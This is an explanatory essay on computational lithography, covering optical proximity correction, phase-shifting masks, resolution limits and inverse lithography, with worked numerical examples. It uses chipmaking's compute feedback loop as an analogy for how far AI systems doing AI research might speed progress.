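# Computational lithography and process simulation: how far computing sped up chipmaking, and what that suggests about AI research

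## How a chip is printed and what simulation can replace

Computational lithography uses simulation and optimization to choose the mask, and sometimes the light source, that will print a wanted pattern on a silicon wafer. The mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. A machine projects a shrunken image of that pattern onto the wafer. Chipmakers also simulate the other manufacturing steps and the resulting transistors, and they use software to lay out circuits. All this computing runs on chips, so each generation of chips helps engineers make the next one.

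That circle can be compared to AI systems doing AI research. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) note in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* that automating the development of chip processes could evoke a so-called singularity, in which AI learns to build more of itself. They add that human engineers still do this work using intuition, experience and often trial and error. How far computing can replace the trials or the engineers depends on what engineers can calculate about chipmaking and what they can learn only from a real wafer.

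### From layout to wafer

A chip starts as a layout, a file of polygons that gives the shapes wanted on every layer. Printing distorts shapes, so software alters the polygons to compensate, a step called optical proximity correction (OPC). A mask shop then writes the altered shapes onto masks with an electron beam.

In the factory, or fab, a machine coats the wafer with resist, a light-sensitive film. A projection machine called a scanner shines light through the mask, and its lens shrinks the image to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the resist. The scanner then shifts the wafer and prints another copy. *Lithography principles*, from the Dutch scanner maker ASML, describes this sequence. A developer liquid washes away either the exposed or the unexposed resist, depending on the chemistry, and what remains acts as a stencil. Plasma etches the pattern into the material below, or an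 implanter drives ions into the openings. Other machines strip the resist and deposit the next film, and the cycle begins again. An advanced logic process takes 600 to 1,000 steps or more, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*.

Instruments check the pattern on each layer at least twice, once in the resist and again after etching, as the manufacturing loop in *Holographic Lithography Simulations drive the ASML EUV roadmap* (Fliervoet and Bottiglieri, 2023) shows. Engineers often have to go back a step because of the results. *How to make lithography patterns print* (De Bisschop, 2015) describes the route from layout to wafer at imec, a Belgian research centre. Software corrects the layout, and a second program looks for weak spots in the predicted print. The mask shop then makes the mask, and engineers print wafers and inspect them. A fault at any stage can force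 a change to the mask, the correction model or the layout itself.

Engineers therefore run physical trials at several points, at very different costs. The cheapest trials test a single step. To develop an etch, an engineer chooses a recipe (pressure, power, gas flows, temperature), runs it on a wafer and examines the result under an electron microscope. Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research put the cost at more than $1,000 per experiment. Engineers typically test about a hundred recipes out of possibly many trillions. The Lam team ran a contest on a simulation of one etch step, out of the hundreds of steps in making a chip, with prices based on actual costs. The most economical of six professional engineers spent $105,000 to reach the target.

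A trial of a new mask adds the time to make the mask. Semiconductor Engineering cites an industry survey in which this took about 7 days for a mask at the 28 nm node and nearly 13 days at 16/20 nm. (A node is a generation of manufacturing technology; names such as "7 nm" no longer state a physical dimension.)

The slowest trials run through the whole process, because some faults show only in a finished transistor or circuit. According to the same article, a fab needs 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer on average. A 28 nm chip has 40 to 50 layers and a 14 or 10 nm chip about 60, and at the time of writing the industry expected 80 to 85 at 7 nm. The article predates extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses 13.5 nm light and can do in one exposure what older scanners do in several, so its figures for the later nodes are estimates for the older method. They still give the order of magnitude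 for a test batch on an advanced process, which is two to three months in the fab, plus time for electrical testing.

A learning cycle is one round of making, measuring and interpreting test wafers. Each cycle takes two to three months, so a team can complete four to six a year if each depends on the result of the last. Teams also overlap batches, which helps when they address independent questions.

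Most of those months are waiting time. Robert Leachman, an engineering professor at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that a wafer may spend one minute under the scanner, while its lot, usually 25 wafers, takes 45 minutes before a robot can move it. Then the lot queues for the next machine. Faster design computers don't shorten that queue, so simulation saves time here only when it makes a trip through the fab unnecessary or more likely to succeed.

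### The resolution limit

Simulation also has a boundary that optics sets. The standard measure of fineness is the half-pitch. In a grating of parallel lines, the pitch is the distance from one line to the next, and the half-pitch is half of that, or the width of a line when lines and gaps are equal. ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* gives the relation that governs the smallest printable size:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

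The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. It equals the sine of the cone's half-angle times the refractive index of the medium next to the wafer, so it can exceed 1 when the lens works through water. The factor k1 covers everything else and measures how hard a pattern is to print. It cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure of a dense grating.

That floor follows from diffraction. A grating on the mask splits the light into separate beams, which spread farther apart as the pitch gets finer. At the wafer, the sines of neighbouring beams' angles differ by the wavelength divided by the pitch (with each sine multiplied by the water's refractive index). The lens must pass at least two beams, because a single beam gives even brightness with no lines. When light strikes the mask straight on, the undiffracted beam runs through the centre of the lens. Its neighbours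 on either side fit only if the wavelength divided by the pitch is no larger than the aperture, which limits k1 to 0.5. Engineers can instead tilt the light, which the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Sophisticated resolution techniques* covers among the main ways of improving resolution. The undiffracted beam then passes near one edge of the lens and a single neighbour near the opposite edge. The two beams can now be twice as far apart, which lowers k1 to 0.25. It can go no lower, because beams any farther apart would not both fit through the lens.

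With 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35, the numbers are:

0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 = 35.7 nm

So the smallest half-pitch such a scanner could print in one exposure is about 36 nm, against about 71 nm with untilted light. ASML's product page for the *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* gives production resolutions close to this limit, 38 nm with two spots of light and 40 nm with four, which correspond to k1 values of about 0.27 and 0.28. ASML announced a scanner with the same aperture for volume production in *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007). Since then, lenses have brought no further gain in resolution at this wavelength. To print finer gratings, chipmakers have had to divide a pattern among several processing steps or use light of a shorter wavelength. By the same formula, the limit for EUV at an aperture of 0.33 is about 10 nm.

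Computing can lower k1 but cannot change the wavelength or the aperture. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes two ways to lower k1: shaping the light that falls on the mask, which some scanners do with an array of 4,000 adjustable mirrors, and choosing the mask pattern by simulation. Neither can take k1 below 0.25, so together they could reduce the half-pitch by at most a factor of two from the limit for untilted light.

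A useful pattern must print reliably despite variations in exposure dose and in focus, which drifts as the wafer's surface rises and falls. The process window is the range of focus and dose within which a pattern prints acceptably, and it tends to shrink as k1 approaches its lower limit. De Bisschop shows a short trench from a 20 nm test chip that came out properly at best focus but had almost vanished after etching when the focus was 50 nm off in one direction. Much of computing's contribution to lithography is to widen this window for patterns that the optics can only just resolve.

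### Three uses of computing

People speak of "simulation" for several activities that relate to physical trials in different ways. It helps to keep prediction, search and generation apart.

Prediction means calculating what a given mask or recipe will produce. According to Fliervoet and Bottiglieri, ASML uses it both to replace experiments, with the aim of using fewer test wafers and less machine time, and for scanners that do not exist yet, where there is no experiment to replace. Prediction is most reliable for the optics. As De Bisschop explains, software can calculate the image in the resist from first principles, given the properties of the lens and the light. For the chemistry of the resist, however, the models used in mask correction are formulas that engineers fit to measurements from printed wafers. *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology*, a review, finds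 that manufacturers also widely use fitted models for etching, since physical models require a deep understanding of the underlying process. This fitting, called calibration, uses up wafers, so a simulator that saves trials later requires some at the start.

Search, or optimization, means finding a good mask, light source or recipe among very many candidates. A program can search inside a simulator, where testing a candidate takes only computing time, and engineers then check the best one on a wafer. The program can also propose real experiments one after another. Each test then still uses a wafer, but choosing better candidates reduces the number of tests needed. A search inside a simulator may settle on a recipe that looks good only because the simulator is wrong about it.

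Generation means producing an object too complex to draw by hand. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan notes that around 1990 engineers corrected mask patterns manually, and only in parts of a design. Software now generates corrections for the whole chip because of the scale of the work. A scanner exposes a field of 26 by 33 mm, while the most exact lithography simulators handle a patch a few micrometres on a side. A full field holds tens of millions of such patches, so mask software has to use faster, approximate models to cover them all. In this use, computing has replaced manual drafting, except for masks so complex that no one would have attempted them without it.

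### Three questions, and the feedback loop

For each technique, we ask whether computing reduced the number of physical trials per node, whether it reduced the effort of researchers and engineers, and whether it made a feature printable that otherwise was not.

Simulation can help in one of these ways without helping in the others. Suppose that it halves the test batches needed to settle each manufacturing step, but the next node has twice as many steps. The chipmaker then runs as many batches as before. Effort can also rise as trials fall, because a company that saves wafers may hire specialists to build, calibrate and maintain the models. And a technique that makes a finer pattern printable may require both more wafers and more staff, since the finer pattern has a narrower process window and needs more checking.

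Claims about the value of computing often cover only whether a chip can be printed. ASML's *Computational lithography* states that chipmakers could not manufacture the latest nodes without such software, and that correcting for distortions became essential at the 130 nm generation. ASML sells the software, but its claim is consistent with the optics described above. The claim does not show whether a node now takes fewer test wafers or engineers than it would have in 1995.

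The same distinction matters for the feedback loop that makes chipmaking interesting as a model for AI. In that loop, better chips make computing cheaper, which allows better masks and processes, which in turn yield better chips. HotHardware's *NVIDIA cuLitho GPU-Accelerates Chip Fab Lithography For A Huge Efficiency Lift* gives the popular version, that designing ever-faster chips takes ever-faster chips. The link from chips to masks is certainly real. NVIDIA, which sells processors for this work, states that one typical set of masks can take 30 million or more hours of processor time, and that 350 systems built on its H100 chip can replace 40,000 conventional ones.

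Whether the loop speeds anything up depends on how much of the improvement at each step carries over to the next. Cheaper computing improves a mask only as far as the models are accurate, and their accuracy depends on measurements of wafers. Better masks lead to a new generation of chips only after learning cycles in the fab, which cheaper computing does not shorten and which have grown longer. The industry association SEMI calculates in *From Latency to Reaction* that the average time for a wafer to pass through a fab has risen by 14.8% a year since 2020, a rate that doubles it in five years. It attributes the rise to more complex processes, denser equipment and stricter quality control. A loop of this kind can operate in every generation and still only offset the rising difficulty of the next one.

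## Optical proximity correction moves from rules to models

Computing improves masks mainly through optical proximity correction. A mask that copied the layout exactly would print the wrong shapes, because the lens collects only part of the light that the mask diffracts. The missing light carries the finest detail of the pattern, so the image on the wafer is blurred. How the blur changes each shape depends on the shapes around it.

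Corners print round because the lens loses fine detail such as a sharp corner. Narrow lines print too short because light spills in around the tip from three sides. A line in a dense group also prints at a different width from an identical line standing alone. In *Subwavelength Optical Lithography*, Kahng and Pati lay a drawn layout over an electron-microscope image of the resist from a 0.22 µm process. The printed lines are clearly shorter than the drawn ones and have round corners.

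Such errors affect the circuit. A transistor's gate is a narrow line whose width helps set the switching speed, and if the end of the line pulls back too far, current can leak past it. *TCAD physical verification for reticle enhancement techniques* (Rieger and Stirniman, 2000) puts the variation in line width at about ±10% when lines are roughly as wide as the wavelength. On a 250 nm line that is 25 nm either way, which is most or all of the error that a typical process can tolerate. The distortions grow quickly once lines are narrower than the wavelength, and some features disappear without correction. Rieger and Stirniman both worked for Avant!, which sold correction software.

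Mask writing, resist chemistry and etching add to the distortion caused by optics. Martin (2011), in *Evolution of process models, part I*, recalls that some people proposed the label PPC to cover these other process steps, but the name OPC was already established.

### Correction by rules

OPC came into practical use in the early 1990s, according to De Bisschop, and many of the early programs worked from tables. To build a table, engineers print a test wafer with lines of many widths and spacings and measure how far each edge misses its target. They interpolate between the measurements so that the table gives a shift, called a bias, for each combination of width and spacing. Software then looks up the bias for each edge in the layout and moves the edge by that amount.

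Line ends and corners need added shapes. A hammerhead, a wider cap on the end of a line, makes up for the shortening. A serif is a small piece that the software adds to an outer corner or cuts out of an inner one. A notch thins a line locally where its neighbours would make it print too wide.

*Automated optical proximity correction* (Otto, Garofalo and colleagues, 1994) describes a complete system of this kind. Its rules adjust edges and corners, and also place small extra shapes that do not themselves print. One program generates the values in the rules, and another applies them to the layout with simple arithmetic. The method was appealing because "comparatively few rules parameters" could represent complicated effects of the image, the wafer surface and the process. In wafer tests, the corrected layouts printed with better edge placement and tolerated more process variation than uncorrected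 ones. This comparison does not show how close the rules came to the best possible mask.

Rules work as long as a few numbers can describe an edge's surroundings. As a rule of thumb, shapes noticeably affect the image of an edge if they lie within about twice the wavelength of the light divided by the numerical aperture of the lens. For 248 nm light and an aperture of 0.53, that distance is about 0.9 µm. In a pattern of 0.5 µm lines and gaps, it includes one neighbouring line on each side. With 0.18 µm lines and gaps, it includes two on each side and the beginning of a third.

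The table grows much faster than the number of neighbours. Suppose engineers distinguish ten values for every width and gap. A table that covers a line's own width and the gap beside it has 100 entries. Adding the neighbour's width and the gap beyond it raises the total to 10,000, for only one side of the line. Corners and line ends need more variables, since shapes can approach them from several directions. The entries come from measurements on printed wafers, so the method needs more measurements just as the features become harder to print.

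### Calculating the image instead

Model-based correction replaces the table of rules with a calculation. The software predicts what a mask will print, compares the prediction with the intended pattern and changes the mask to reduce the difference. It can therefore correct arrangements of shapes that no one has put on a test wafer.

Engineers had been able to simulate lithography for years. Martin credits Rick Dill's team at IBM with the first mathematical account, in 1975, of how resist responds to exposure and development. The University of California at Berkeley followed with SAMPLE, the first simulation package, and commercial programs appeared in the 1990s. These simulators modelled the resist in three dimensions, including its chemical reactions and diffusion. Even as computers got faster, engineers could use them only on areas of tens of square micrometres or less.

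By 1996 Nicolas Cobb and colleagues at Berkeley had worked out a mathematical framework that was fast enough for a whole chip. Its starting point was a description of imaging that the physicist Harold Hopkins had published in the 1950s. The light source of a scanner illuminates the mask from a range of directions. Light from different directions does not interfere, so each direction forms its own image, and the brightness of the final image is the sum of them all. Hopkins gathered the effects of the source and the lens into a single function, T:

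I(x) = ∬ T(f, g) M(f) M*(g) e^(2πi(f − g)x) df dg

Here I(x) is the brightness at a point x on the wafer, and M(f) is the strength of the mask pattern at spatial frequency f, where higher frequencies correspond to finer detail. The asterisk marks the complex conjugate. T(f, g) is the weight given to each pair of frequencies and does not depend on the mask. Using the formula directly takes a lot of computation because it sums over pairs, and a patch of mask with 1,000 frequency components has a million of them.

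Cobb's framework used an approximation called the sum of coherent systems. It splits T into a series of separate parts, much as one can break a matrix into its eigenvectors. The formula then becomes:

I(x) = Σ λk |φk ⊗ m|²

The function m equals 1 where the mask is clear and 0 where it is opaque. Each φk is a kernel, a fixed pattern of weights, and ⊗ denotes convolution, which uses those weights to take a weighted sum of the mask around each point. Each number λk (not a wavelength here) sets how much its kernel contributes. Each term is the image that one optical system with fully coherent light would form, hence the name.

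The kernels matter less as k increases, so the software can stop early, often after a few dozen or fewer. Because all the terms are positive, leaving some out makes the calculated image slightly too dim. The kernels need no fitting to wafer data. They are also the same for every pattern, so the software calculates them once and applies them across the whole mask.

The same formula allows several other savings. Convolution is linear, so a program can calculate the contribution of a right-angled polygon by summing values at its corners, which it looks up in a precomputed table. When an edge moves, the program adds or subtracts only the thin strip that changed. The kernels fade with distance, so shapes more than a micrometre or two away hardly matter, and many processors can work on separate pieces of the chip in parallel. The total work then grows roughly in proportion to the chip's area.

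The next step is to turn the brightness into a resist shape. In the simplest resist model, the resist changes wherever the brightness exceeds a fixed threshold, so the printed edge lies where the two are equal. Later models let the threshold vary. One from the software company Mentor Graphics relates an edge's position to the highest and lowest brightness nearby and to the slope and curvature of the image. Such models need calibration on printed wafers.

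These models left out much of the physics, but little that mask correction needed. A rigorous simulator predicts the full profile of the resist, while mask correction needs only the outline of the pattern in one plane. Martin gives this dropped dimension as an important reason the software could cover areas several orders of magnitude larger. Rieger and Stirniman give another reason, which is that mask correction deals with a process engineers have already settled. A simpler model can therefore describe the combined effect of the mechanisms in that process, though it loses accuracy when the process changes. Process developers need a simulator that represents each mechanism separately, because they want to know what happens if they change the resist or the baking temperature.

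Some of the early software's omissions began to matter later. The software ignored the polarization of light, which matters with large apertures, and treated the mask's light-blocking layer as infinitely thin. De Bisschop compared wafer measurements of three small test patterns from a 20 nm process with two rigorous simulations. The simulation that included the mask's thickness qualitatively reproduced the observed shifts in best focus, while the thin-mask simulation produced only small shifts. The effect was much weaker in the logic circuits of the same process. From the early 2000s, software companies added approximate treatments of mask thickness, since solving the full equations of electromagnetism across a mask remained impossible. In 2011, Martin described an accuracy of about 1 nm as achievable for full-chip models.

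### Moving the edges

With a fast model, the software can correct the mask by adjusting it repeatedly. It cuts every edge in the layout into short fragments, usually shorter near corners, where the error changes quickly. It then simulates the print and measures the edge placement error (EPE), the distance between where each fragment prints and where the design puts it. If a fragment prints too far in, the software moves it out on the mask, and vice versa. Each move also changes the light that reaches neighbouring fragments, so the software repeats the simulation and adjustment until the errors are small enough.

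A single edge shows how this converges. Suppose that it prints 12 nm off target and that the printed edge moves 1.5 nm for each nanometre of mask movement, with the mask measured at the scale of the wafer. The software corrects by half the error each time. It moves the mask edge by 6 nm, the printed edge moves by 9 nm, and the error falls to 3 nm. The next two rounds reduce it to 0.75 nm and 0.19 nm. In general,

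new error = old error × (1 − step × response)

where the step is the fraction of the error that the software corrects, here 0.5, and the response is 1.5. The factor in brackets is 0.25, so three-quarters of the error disappears in every round.

Near the resolution limit, a small change on the mask can produce a much larger change on the wafer. Suppose a printed edge is 12 nm out of place, each round moves the mask edge by half the remaining error, and the printed edge moves 4.5 nm for every nanometer the mask edge moves. The first correction of 6 nm then moves the printed edge by 27 nm, so it ends up 15 nm off on the other side. Each round multiplies the error by −1.25, so the next two rounds leave the edge 18.75 nm and about 23.4 nm off, and the procedure diverges. It converges only if the step (here 0.5) times the response (here 4.5) lies between 0 and 2.

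A smaller step solves the problem for one edge, but edges that strongly influence each other are harder to correct. Suppose each printed edge of a narrow line moves out 2.5 nm when its own mask edge moves out 1 nm, and 2 nm when the opposite mask edge does. Alone, each edge would have a response of 2.5 and would converge. But when both edges are 12 nm too far in, both mask edges move out together and the effective response is 4.5, so the errors grow exactly as before. When one edge is too far in and the other is equally too far out, the two influences nearly cancel and the effective response is only 0.5.

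No single step suits both cases well. A step of 0.2 removes 90% of the shared error in each round but only 10% of the opposed error, which then takes 22 rounds to shrink tenfold. A better solver puts all the influences into a matrix and calculates moves for all the fragments at once. In this two-edge example, it would find the right answer in one round. Real images do not change in exact proportion to the moves, so it would need several rounds, but far fewer than a procedure that treats every edge as independent.

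The software also needs a sensible target. No lens can print a square corner, so a program that tried to remove all the error there would keep distorting the mask uselessly. Rieger and Stirniman describe software that rounds the corners of the drawn layout before comparing it with the predicted print. It also allows a different tolerance for each kind of feature, tightest for transistor gates and looser for wiring. This kind of correction still starts with the drawn shape and adjusts its edges, a restriction that inverse lithography later removed.

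### Assist features

Moving edges can give a line the right width at best focus, but an isolated line may still print at the wrong width after a small drift in focus. A dense grating tolerates focus drift better under suitably tilted light. The grating sends two beams through the lens at equal angles on opposite sides of the centre, and a change of focus delays both by the same amount, so their interference pattern stays intact. An isolated line sends light through the lens over a continuous range of angles, and a change of focus delays each part differently.

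Assist features, also called scattering bars, are thin bars on the mask beside an isolated line that make it behave more like part of a grating. They are too narrow to print in the resist themselves. Semiconductor Digest describes a test layout with bars 40 nm wide, 120 nm from the main feature. The bars were placed by rule, and model-based OPC corrected the layout. Rules and models were often combined this way because the main shapes need correction for the light that the bars redirect.

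De Bisschop's method for developing such rules at imec combines physical trials with simulation. His team prints a test mask with many line spacings and many trial arrangements of bars, then discards every arrangement in which a bar shows up on the wafer. It uses a rigorous simulator to rank the rest by how much focus error the main line can tolerate. The team then prints the best candidates at a range of focus settings to confirm the result, and tries further rules if they fall short. De Bisschop considers it an important advantage that the method uses real wafers to check whether bars print.

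These rules take a long time to make and have the same weakness as the early bias tables. They usually place the bars well in a regular row of lines, but in an irregular gap, several placements may satisfy the rule, and the software may pick one that performs poorly out of focus. Developers therefore tried using models to place the bars too.

### Phase-shifting masks and the SEMATECH result

OPC can correct only features that the scanner can print. Kahng and Pati give an example from the late 1990s, when attempts to make transistor gates below 180 nm with 248 nm scanners typically left nothing on the wafer to correct. To print gates that small, chipmakers changed the mask in another way.

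A phase-shifting mask, which Marc Levenson and colleagues proposed in 1982, alters light waves as well as blocking them. In the alternating type, the glass thickness differs between neighbouring openings, so light from one emerges half a wave out of step with light from the next. Where the two overlap, the crests of one meet the troughs of the other and they cancel, leaving a sharp dark line between the openings. With an ordinary mask, stray light from both sides would add up there and wash out the line.

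When a phase-shifting mask carries a grating, the light from neighbouring openings has opposite signs, so the wave repeats only after two openings and the undiffracted beam disappears. Two beams remain, one on each side of the centre at half the usual angle. Both fit through the lens down to a k1 of 0.25, the same limit as with tilted light.

In 1998 SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, reported combining both techniques. Semiconductor Digest's *"Manufacturable" 100-nm features from 248-nm lithography* (1998) describes the year-long work, which involved the mask maker Photronics, the chipmaker National Semiconductor and the software supplier MicroUnity. Using 248 nm light and a lens with a numerical aperture of 0.53, the team printed features 100 nm wide, less than half the wavelength, and controlled their width well.

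This is consistent with the resolution limit, which for that lens puts the smallest half-pitch of a dense grating at 0.25 × 248 / 0.53, or about 117 nm. The 100 nm refers to the width of single features, which can be narrower than the half-pitch if the gaps between them are wider. In a phase-shifted image, the brightness falls to zero at the centre of the dark line and rises on both sides, so a higher exposure dose makes the printed line thinner. Thinner lines improve transistor speed more than density, and Rieger and Stirniman explain that chipmakers intended to use alternating masks selectively on gates, to get faster transistors on a chip of conventional scale.

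To isolate the effect of OPC, the SEMATECH team compared line widths with and without it at the same exposure dose, against the 100 nm target. The phase shifts provided the resolution, and OPC, in the form of scattering bars and small biases, corrected width errors caused by neighbouring shapes. John Petersen, who led the project, said that OPC could overcome those errors while the phase-shifting technique kept its full gain in resolution. Other results with alternating masks also reflect mainly the phase shifts. Kahng and Pati show Motorola gates 90 nm long, and Semiconductor Digest later reported gates of 50 nm, with sizes down to 25 nm possible using 248 nm and 193 nm light.

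Engineers at SEMATECH did much of the design work in simulation, which saved them from trying many designs physically. They used one program, PROLITH, to set the size and position of the corrections and another, TEMPEST, to choose the shape of the mask surface. They still validated the design on test masks without OPC, made new masks with OPC, and took thousands of measurements from printed resist to find the best process conditions.

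Its main economic promise was to postpone buying new equipment. Robert Socha, a National Semiconductor engineer on the project, hoped that the company's 248 nm machines would "survive a few more generations". Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech team makes 100-nm features* (1998) likewise predicted that such results would delay the need for non-optical machines.

Phase-shifting masks also create a computing problem. Neighbouring openings that lie close together must have opposite phases, and only two phases are available. Three openings that are all close to one another cannot meet this condition, and neither can any ring with an odd number of openings in which each must have the opposite phase to the next. Kahng and Pati treat the layout as a graph of these conflicts and look for the set that can be removed by moving shapes apart with the least change to the layout. An early method listed every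 odd ring, and the number of rings can grow exponentially with the size of the layout. Later algorithms find the best solution without listing the rings, an improvement that did not depend on faster processors.

### Adoption, and the work it created

Kahng and Pati date the printing of features smaller than the wavelength of the light used to the 0.35 µm generation. In *Automated inspection of OPC and PSM masks* (1997), Staud, Huang and colleagues expected optical scanners with OPC and phase-shifting masks to become the industry norm below 0.25 µm, because electron-beam and X-ray printing were costly and complex. The forecast held for OPC, which nearly all leading chipmakers used in some form at 0.25 µm and below by 2000, according to Rieger and Stirniman. Alternating phase-shifting masks were only then about to enter production at leading companies, nearly twenty years after their invention,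 though a weaker type was already common for contact holes.

The change from rules to models was gradual. In 2000 some chipmakers still made corrections with general layout-checking tools, while makers of advanced memory chips and processors were increasingly buying model-based software. According to ASML, correction became essential at the 130 nm generation, which followed soon afterwards. By the 20 nm generation, the imec process that De Bisschop describes used models for the image, the resist and the etching, but still allowed rules for placing assist features.

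Full-chip correction gave engineers new things to check. An ordinary layout check can confirm that a corrected mask has no gaps too small for the mask shop to make, but not that the mask will print the right shapes. Engineers therefore began to simulate the whole corrected chip a second time and compare the predicted outlines with the design. They also had to look for assist features that might print by accident.

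Corrections also became harder to reuse. Designers build much of a chip from small standard circuits, called cells, which appear many times. If the correction of an edge depends on shapes outside its cell, two copies of the same cell may need different mask shapes, and the software can no longer correct one copy and repeat it. The extra shapes also make mask files larger and masks slower to write and inspect. Kahng and Pati therefore proposed close control of the gates and wires that limit the circuit's speed, and less effort elsewhere.

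Some layouts had no satisfactory correction, and designers had to redraw them. Rieger and Stirniman report that engineers often discovered this only when they applied corrections to a finished layout, and then lost much time and money reworking the design. They recommend running correction and simulation during layout, starting with the standard cells.

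## Inverse lithography and its wait for faster computers

Inverse lithography technology (ILT) computes a mask from the pattern wanted on the wafer, rather than moving the edges of the drawn shapes as OPC does. The resulting mask may look quite unlike the drawing. For a square contact hole, for example, it can be a rounded blob with curved bars around it. Researchers proposed the idea in 1981, yet in 2025 chipmakers still used it mainly on small, difficult parts of a chip. The method did have to wait for faster computers, as is often said, but the machines that write masks also held it back, and for some years chipmakers had another way to widen their process windows.

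### The mask as an optimization problem

*Inverse Lithography Technology (ILT) Under Chip Manufacture Context* (2026) is a review by researchers at Tsinghua University and a Chinese software company. It treats a lithography simulator as a function from mask to printed pattern and defines the ideal mask as the output of that function run in reverse.

In general no such reverse function exists, because different masks can print the same pattern. Suppose two masks carry gratings with pitches of 50 nm and 60 nm at wafer scale, each with lines and gaps of equal width. A 193 nm scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35 cannot resolve any pitch below about 71 nm, so only the undiffracted beam reaches the wafer. In the simple optical model, both masks then produce the same even brightness. The resist loses more information, because it records only where the brightness exceeds a threshold. Some targets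 also have no exact solution, because no mask can print the square corners of a drawn layout.

Engineers therefore look for the mask with the smallest error. They define a cost, a number that is low when a mask prints well:

C(m) = Σp wp ∬ v(x, y) [Zp(x, y) − T(x, y)]² dx dy + R(m)

Here m is the mask, and T is the target, equal to 1 where the resist should receive enough light and 0 elsewhere. Zp is the simulated resist pattern under condition p, one combination of focus and dose. The weight wp sets how much that condition counts, and v gives more weight to critical features. R(m) penalizes masks that are hard to make, such as those with very narrow gaps. Some programs treat mask rules as fixed limits instead.

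Summing the error over conditions makes the software optimize for a wide process window as well as a good image at best focus. Suppose mask A has an error of 0 at best focus and 9 at 50 nm on either side, while mask B has errors of 2 and 4. A is better at best focus, but when all three settings are weighted equally, A's total error is 18 and B's is 10, so the software selects B.

### One round of the search

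The simplest way to represent the mask is as a grid of pixels, each either clear or opaque. A patch of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 2^1,000,000 possible masks, so no program can try them all. Gradient methods let each pixel take values between 0 (opaque) and 1 (clear), then calculate whether making it slightly clearer would raise or lower the cost function.

This calculation needs smooth functions. With a sharp resist threshold, a tiny change in the mask usually leaves every point on the same side of the threshold, so the cost stays the same and gives the program no direction. ILT programs typically replace the threshold with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

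Z = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(I − t)))

I is the brightness, t the threshold and a the steepness of the curve. With t = 0.30 and a = 50, a brightness of 0.28 gives Z = 0.27 and a brightness of 0.32 gives 0.73. At a brightness of 0.20, well away from the edge, Z is only 0.007.

The pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The 2026 review credits Amyn Poonawala and colleagues with removing this restriction by optimizing an intermediate variable. If a pixel's value is m = (1 + cos θ)/2, for example, θ can take any value and m stays in range, so standard optimization methods work without special treatment of the limits.

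Consider one round for a small, isolated contact hole. The program starts with a mask that copies the drawn square. It simulates the image at each focus and dose setting, applies the sigmoid and subtracts the target. The hole prints too small, so the largest differences lie just inside the target's edge. The program then works backwards through the optical model to find how each mask pixel affects those differences. For one focus and dose setting, without weights or penalties, the gradient is:

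G = 4a Σk λk Re{φk† ⊗ [(Z − T) Z(1 − Z) (φk ⊗ m)]}

The kernels φk and their weights λk come from the sum of coherent systems, which OPC software also uses. The dagger marks a kernel rotated by 180 degrees and complex-conjugated, and Re means the real part. The factor Z(1 − Z) is largest at the printed edge, so errors there have the most influence.

This formula needs about as many convolutions as the simulation itself, and it gives the derivative for all million pixels at once. Testing the pixels one at a time would take a million separate calculations. The program then changes the whole mask by a small step δ:

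new mask = old mask − δ × G

If the program uses θ, it updates θ in the same way and recalculates the mask. Pixels just outside the hole become clearer, so the hole grows. Pixels farther away may also become clearer if light passing through them helps keep the printed hole the right size when the focus drifts. Over many rounds, these pixels can grow into assist features. OPC software usually places assist features first and holds them fixed while it corrects the main shapes, whereas ILT optimizes both together.

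The program repeats the round until the mask stops improving, then makes every pixel fully clear or opaque and checks the mask rules. The result is a good mask near the starting point, but it may not be the best one possible. ILT can replace some of the test masks and hand-written rules that engineers use to place assist features, but it still relies on resist and etch models that engineers calibrate on wafers.

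### Moving curves with level sets

Luminescent Technologies, the company that first sold ILT, searched with level sets instead. This method describes the mask by a surface above it. The height of the surface at any point is the distance to the nearest edge, positive inside a clear shape and negative outside, so the edges lie where the height is zero. To move an edge, the program raises or lowers the surface:

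∂ψ/∂s = V |∇ψ|

Here ψ is the height, s measures the progress of the search, and V is the speed at which the edge moves outward. The program chooses V at each point to reduce the cost. For a clear line 60 nm wide, the surface is 30 nm high at the centre and falls by 1 nm for every nanometre outward. Raising the surface by 5 nm moves each edge out by 5 nm, so the line becomes 70 nm wide.

Level sets let shapes appear, merge or split without special handling. The review shows a contact hole that gains two assist features, so that one closed curve becomes three. A program that followed the curve from point to point would have to deal with a sudden jump. With level sets, the surface rises smoothly on either side of the hole, and the new shapes appear where it passes zero. The method also lets the program concentrate on the edges, which reduces the number of variables.

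### From pixel flipping to a product

Bahaa Saleh and Soheil Sayegh of the University of Wisconsin–Madison published the first inverse lithography method in 1981. Their program started with a guess at the mask, flipped pixels at random, and kept the changes that improved the result. Saleh later worked with Nashold on masks with continuous shades of grey, which are easier to optimize but cannot be used in production. In the early 1990s, Yong Liu and Avideh Zakhor at Berkeley tried several other methods, including branch-and-bound, which rules out whole groups of masks without testing each one.

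Most of these programs took far too long for practical use. But chipmakers had little need for them in 1981, when features were still larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Even in the 1990s, simple rules were enough for many layouts. A much faster computer would have made the early experiments easier, but it would not have given chipmakers a strong reason to adopt the method.

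Luminescent began developing its product in 2003 and announced it in 2005. The leading chipmakers were then preparing to print the 45 nm generation with dry scanners, which had narrow process windows. In one test, Luminescent and the chipmaker UMC compared OPC and ILT on contact holes in a 45 nm memory circuit. ILT widened the range of usable focus from 120 to 200 nm, and wafers showed a similar trend.

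Then, at the 45 nm generation, chipmakers adopted immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the wafer. This widened the process window enough to remove the immediate need for ILT, so demand for the first commercial ILT product was weak. Its computing times were also long.

Much of this history comes from Leo Pang, who introduced the name ILT and wrote the main account of its development. He was an executive at Luminescent from 2004 to 2014 and later chief product officer at D2S, another ILT supplier, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Quest For Curvilinear Photomasks*. Both companies' results therefore come largely from people with a commercial interest in the method, although chipmakers took part in the wafer tests.

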